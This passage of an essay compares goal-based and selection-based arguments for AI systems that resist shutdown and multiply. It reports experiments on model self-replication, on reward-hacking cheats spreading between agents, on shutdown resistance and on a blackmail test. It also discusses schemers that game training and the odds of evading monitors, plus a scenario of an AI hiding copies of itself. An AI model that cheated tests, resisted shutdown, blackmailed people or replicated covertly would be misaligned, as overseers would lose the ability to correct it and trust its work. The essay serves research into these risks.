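The test conditions made copying easier. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compared RepliBench with a more positive 2025 study by Pan and colleagues and found that neither showed sustained replication without human help against realistic obstacles. The newer tests show much more complete copying, but they do not show this either.

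These studies mainly provide evidence about retention and differences in fitness. A model that copies its own weights exactly passes on all its traits, and GLM-5.2 could reach machines that smaller models could not. The studies provide much less evidence about variation among the copies. A single model could spread to millions of devices without evolving, just as most computer viruses spread without evolving.

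In Anthropic's most interesting result for the argument from selection, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that success at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. So copies can inherit useful information even when their weights stay the same. This is retention, and it would become selection if copies had different notes and those with better notes left more descendants.

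### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Traits can also spread among AI systems that never copy themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The agents could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

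Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three further rounds, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings.

This resembles the retention without reproduction that Hendrycks described, since agents picked up the behaviour from work they could see, and no agent had to copy itself. In one of the experiments, every cheating agent took the idea from its teammate but wrote its own code. But the habit did not last well. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's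 notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

There was also variation, at least between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The fitness results measure how often agents copied the cheat, which depended on how the record labelled it. When the record added that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. A check before acceptance therefore selects against cheating much more effectively than a complaint afterwards.

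The cheats spread by imitation, which is not selection for survival among AI systems. The models' weights stayed fixed, and Vaid did not keep, remove or copy any agent because it had cheated. Selection would begin if developers kept the systems whose work passed the checks, or trained new models on the accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would produce lasting misalignment.

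## Where the two arguments agree, differ and combine

Both arguments predict that, unless people take precautions, some AI systems will resist removal, gather resources and multiply, although nobody built them to. The argument from goals predicts what a single capable agent would do, while the argument from selection predicts which systems will be common after many rounds of keeping and copying. A system that hid a backup of itself to finish a job would be evidence for the argument from goals, but neither for nor against selection. If systems that are hard to remove slowly became a larger share of the total, though none of them planned anything, that would be evidence only for the argument from selection.

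| | Argument from goals | Argument from selection |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | One agent with foresight | A varying population whose traits persist and affect how many copies there are |
| How soon the behaviour appears | As soon as an agent sees that it would help | After enough rounds of keeping and copying |
| What survival is | A means to the agent's goal | A by-product of copying, whether or not the systems want it |
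| What lasts | The final goal, perhaps in a different machine | Whatever gets copied, with or without the goal |
| What would prevent it | Goals or rules that make resistance not worthwhile | Control over which systems people keep and copy, or copying without variation |

Instrumental convergence also requires more intelligence than natural selection does. An agent has to be fairly clever to foresee a shutdown and plan around it, but a virus can evolve without foreseeing anything. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warn that AI capable of evolving might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

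In his lecture slides *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks adds a difference of degree. He attributes to his opponents the idea that an instrumental incentive "will go to infinity", and argues that competition instead rewards balance. A system that hoards more computing power than it can use will fall behind a rival that uses the surplus to copy itself. This is a fair point about competing systems, but Bostrom had already applied his prediction of unlimited expansion mainly to a singleton, which has no competitors.

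### Evolved aliens and designed minds

Bostrom thought that an intelligent alien's motives would be easier to understand than an AI's, because the alien would have evolved. It would not be surprising if the alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders. A designed mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

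While it is counting, the sand-counter may defend itself as hard as the alien does. Once it is sure of its total, it no longer needs to survive, but the alien still wants to live. If Hendrycks is right, AI systems that go through enough selection could come to resemble the alien, and finishing their work would no longer make them safe to switch off.

### Two cases where the predictions part

Suppose an AI system runs a seed bank, and its final goal is to save as many plant species as possible. Its owner offers to replace it with a better system that is meant to have the same goal. The old system expects to save 100 more species if it stays. It expects the new one to save 150 if it shares the goal and none if it doesn't. The old system should therefore accept, and even has a reason to help with the handover, if it is more than two-thirds sure that its successor shares its goal. Bostrom suggested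 that for software of this kind, the continuity of a goal might be a key part of what survival means.

The argument from selection gives a different answer, which depends on what the successor inherits. Some systems might accept replacement by better ones while others obstruct it. If a successor inherits the willingness to be replaced, that trait continues in a better system and may spread. If the owner buys the successor from another company, the trait may end with the system that had it, while the obstructive systems keep running. After many attempted replacements of this kind, most of the remaining systems could be obstructive, even if obstruction makes their own goals harder to achieve.

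An experimenter could tell a system that it will be replaced and give it good evidence that its successor shares its goal. If the system still resisted replacement, reasoning about that goal alone would probably not explain why, though the system might distrust the evidence or value doing the work itself.

Suppose the seed bank system copies itself, and a later update slightly changes the copy's goal. The copy counts a species as saved once its genome is on file, so it switches off the freezers. The original has a strong reason to repair the copy or shut it down, even though their code is almost identical. In Omohundro's more extreme version, a malicious suggestion turns a book-loving agent into one that burns books.

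Selection does not favour the original goal over the changed one. Files cost less than freezers, so the copy can spend the savings on more copies. If the original's line doubles each round and the copy's triples, the copy's line will be about 58 times as large after ten rounds, and selection would have spread the version that the original had most reason to stop.

The arguments also differ on how the two systems would treat each other. Hendrycks expects selfish systems to be nepotistic, favouring others that carry much of the same information, and few systems could be more closely related than these two. According to the argument from goals, the resemblance doesn't matter if the copy is letting the seeds die.

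*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that agents have any instrumental reason to keep their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. This may show that an agent can change its own goal without being irrational. But if a copy's goal changes, the original still has a reason to act against the copy, because it has kept its own goal and can see the copy working against that goal.

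### How each argument can lead to the other

Hendrycks needs to explain where the first systems that resist removal come from, and he can use the argument from goals to do so. Companies want systems that can finish long, loosely specified jobs, so selection favours agents that plan. An agent that plans can work out that it won't finish the job if someone switches it off. Resistance to shutdown can therefore arise from planning without anyone selecting for it.

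This also weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that appeals to deception are circular, because a system could have acquired survival as a goal from its task, without ever being selected for selfishness.

Hendrycks uses both arguments, and his wording can make them hard to tell apart. In his slides, he calls self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation". The phrase describes an effect of the behaviour rather than a goal of the agent, just as green skin helps a viper that has never thought about its colour. Elsewhere in the slides, he distinguishes camouflage from the deception of a chimpanzee that misleads others about where food is. Selection can explain camouflage without any reasoning by the animal. The chimpanzee reasons about means, and selection explains how it gained that ability.

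An agent that copies itself to protect a project can also start a process of selection, which begins if the copies vary in ways that meet Lewontin's conditions. The agent has a reason to prevent this, since changed copies may work against its goal. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how it might do so. Error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, and encryption could ensure that almost any random change destroyed a machine instead of producing a working variant, so the population could spread without evolving.

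Bostrom doubted that exact copying would be enough. He was writing mainly about uploads (digital copies of human minds), but his reasons apply to any copies that learn. Initially identical copies can come to differ as they gain abilities or pick up ideas, and preventing this might mean banning experiment and improvement altogether. Even a rare change can matter. Suppose learning alters the goals of one copy in a thousand, and the altered copies multiply 10% faster in each round. They will make up half of the population after about 73 rounds, even if no other copies change.

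To avoid this, the founder would have to inspect its copies and repair or remove the altered ones. It would be domesticating its own descendants and, like human developers, could miss any that behaved well only during inspections.

Selection and foresight can also push agents in the same direction at different speeds. Omohundro argued that both economic competition and evolution make agents more rational, because rivals profit from one another's mistakes. One of his examples is a traveller who drives in circles between three cities. A rival who could charge the traveller $10 for each move would gain $30 per lap.

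But competition acts only on the faults that rivals are currently exploiting. A self-improving system can look for faults that no rival has found yet, and remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. It might become consistent within one lifetime, while selection would take many generations or leave some faults in place indefinitely.

Selection can remove values that an agent with foresight would keep. An agent that spends a tenth of its income on protecting wildlife because it cares about wildlife is not making a mistake it would want to correct. But a rival that spends that tenth on copying itself may outgrow it, so the agent may lose influence because of the values it has most reason to keep.

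In his 2004 paper on this danger, Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A single country could tax or ban efficient kinds of agent that lacked anything worth valuing, but it would then be less productive than countries without such rules, and selection would reappear as competition between countries. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the rules in force if it also prevented challengers from arising within. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a powerful machine.

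This conclusion depends on the assumption that what we value is a handicap in competition, which Bostrom did not claim to know. Where customers reward safety, as they do in aviation, a country might keep its rules without falling behind.

The argument from goals describes one way a singleton could arise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligent AI to want as few equals as possible, because it would have to share resources with them. It would try to stop people from building others. If it succeeded, it would end selection among independent AI systems, perhaps before selection had much time to act.

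### Training as selection among motives

Something like selection also happens inside a single model during training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. Some of these patterns are motives, which favour actions predicted to bring about a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris estimate how well a motive will do by asking how much the actions it favours will increase its own influence on the finished model.

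Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting good marks from another model. In the simplest version, three kinds of motive do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over the finished model.
- Schemers want something that lies beyond training, such as more paperclips in the long run. They seek reward because the training process will otherwise remove them before they can act on that goal.
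- Kludges are mixtures of narrow motives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn the full reward.

The two arguments combine in the case of schemers, AI systems that try to do well in training because they reason that it will give them power later. Training selects their motive only because it leads to this reasoning. Training can also select against the motive that developers intended. If a test is faulty, an agent that wants to write correct code will get less reward than one that wants to pass the test.

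All three kinds behave alike in training, but Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could tell some of them apart by credibly offering a high reward for a harmful action. An agent that wants reward will accept the offer, even though developers will then try to train that tendency out. An agent that wants to keep its influence will refuse, and so will a competent schemer. Developers who discard every model that accepts may therefore be selecting for schemers without noticing.

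It is unclear which kind training is most likely to produce. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which seems to make schemers more likely. A commenter replied that such counts are worthless without knowing what neural networks tend to learn, which is close to Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, however, points out that an agent that simply wants reward can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. Mallen and Shlegeris add that schemers that only pursue reward in training might eventually come to want it for its own sake. If the same thing happened with survival, a sand-counter could come to want survival for its own sake, which would make it more like Bostrom's alien.

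The behavioral selection model is least informative about systems that reflect on their own motives. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out this reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. The post also says that motives will probably keep changing after training, especially if systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate.

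### Relying on one argument alone

Boudry takes the evolutionary danger seriously, but only if AI systems go feral. He regards selection as a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. In a 2026 essay for Human Progress, he argues that believers in instrumental convergence project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines. A chess program does not resist being unplugged just before checkmate. Designers can give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and always give way to new instructions. They can also add a rule that cuts a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

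The shutdown tests partly support him, since o4-mini stopped interfering when its instructions clearly put shutdown first. But setting the reward for resisting shutdown to zero can still leave an incentive to resist, because training can punish only the resistance that someone notices. Suppose finishing a job earns 1, accepting a shutdown earns 0 because the job remains unfinished, and monitors catch nine out of ten attempts to resist. An agent that resists then earns 0.1 on average, more than it gets by complying. Designers could fix this example by rewarding the agent with more than 0.1 for accepting shutdown, but they would have to know how often it could escape notice.

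Boudry also discusses a test in which Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. He plausibly attributes this to role-play, since the contrived scenario pointed heavily towards blackmail and Claude had learned from many stories about scheming people. But he acknowledges that a model that acts out deception can do real damage if it has access to someone's email and bank account.

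Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on an AI's goals. They expect a superintelligent AI to have a huge number of strange preferences and to want to survive to fulfil them. They imagine it hiding copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and later building factories that people could not shut down.

Yudkowsky and Soares arrive at their list of plans by asking what they would do in the AI's place. The list shows what an agent with a lasting goal could gain from those plans, but not that training will produce such an agent. If training produces a mix of narrow motives instead, there may be no lasting goal for the plans to serve. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that one open-ended preference among thousands would be enough. That would be true only if no other preference stood in its way, and a preference for obeying people might.

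The hidden copies would also be a risk to the AI itself. A copy in the desert protects the AI's goals only while it still shares them, and a copy that learns out of contact might become one of the rivals that the AI wanted to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for this problem with upgrades. They expect the AI to make upgrades only as far as it can keep the new versions aligned with its own preferences.

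In *There is only one goal*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Freestone reverses the order of means and ends by arguing that self-perpetuation is the only final goal, and that everything else an organism does either serves it or tends to disappear. His example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It glows only when a chemical signal shows that many others of its kind are nearby, which normally means it is inside the squid, where it gets sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backwards to treat the bacterium's survival as a by-product of its glowing, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

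He admits that it is a tautology that things which fail to perpetuate themselves tend to disappear, and we cannot infer from it what an agent wants. Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could, and few do. People evolved desires for things like sex and raising children, which used to lead to enough descendants. An agent can also achieve a goal without lasting long. For example, a system built for a ten-day project can finish on the tenth day and stop.

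Freestone concludes that we are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks we give AI systems are unconnected to their survival and reproduction. But in commercial systems they are already connected, because companies keep and copy the systems that do their tasks well. If Freestone applied his claim about goals to the seed bank, he could also predict that a system whose only final goal was to perpetuate itself would refuse to make way for an unrelated successor, however many more species the successor could save.
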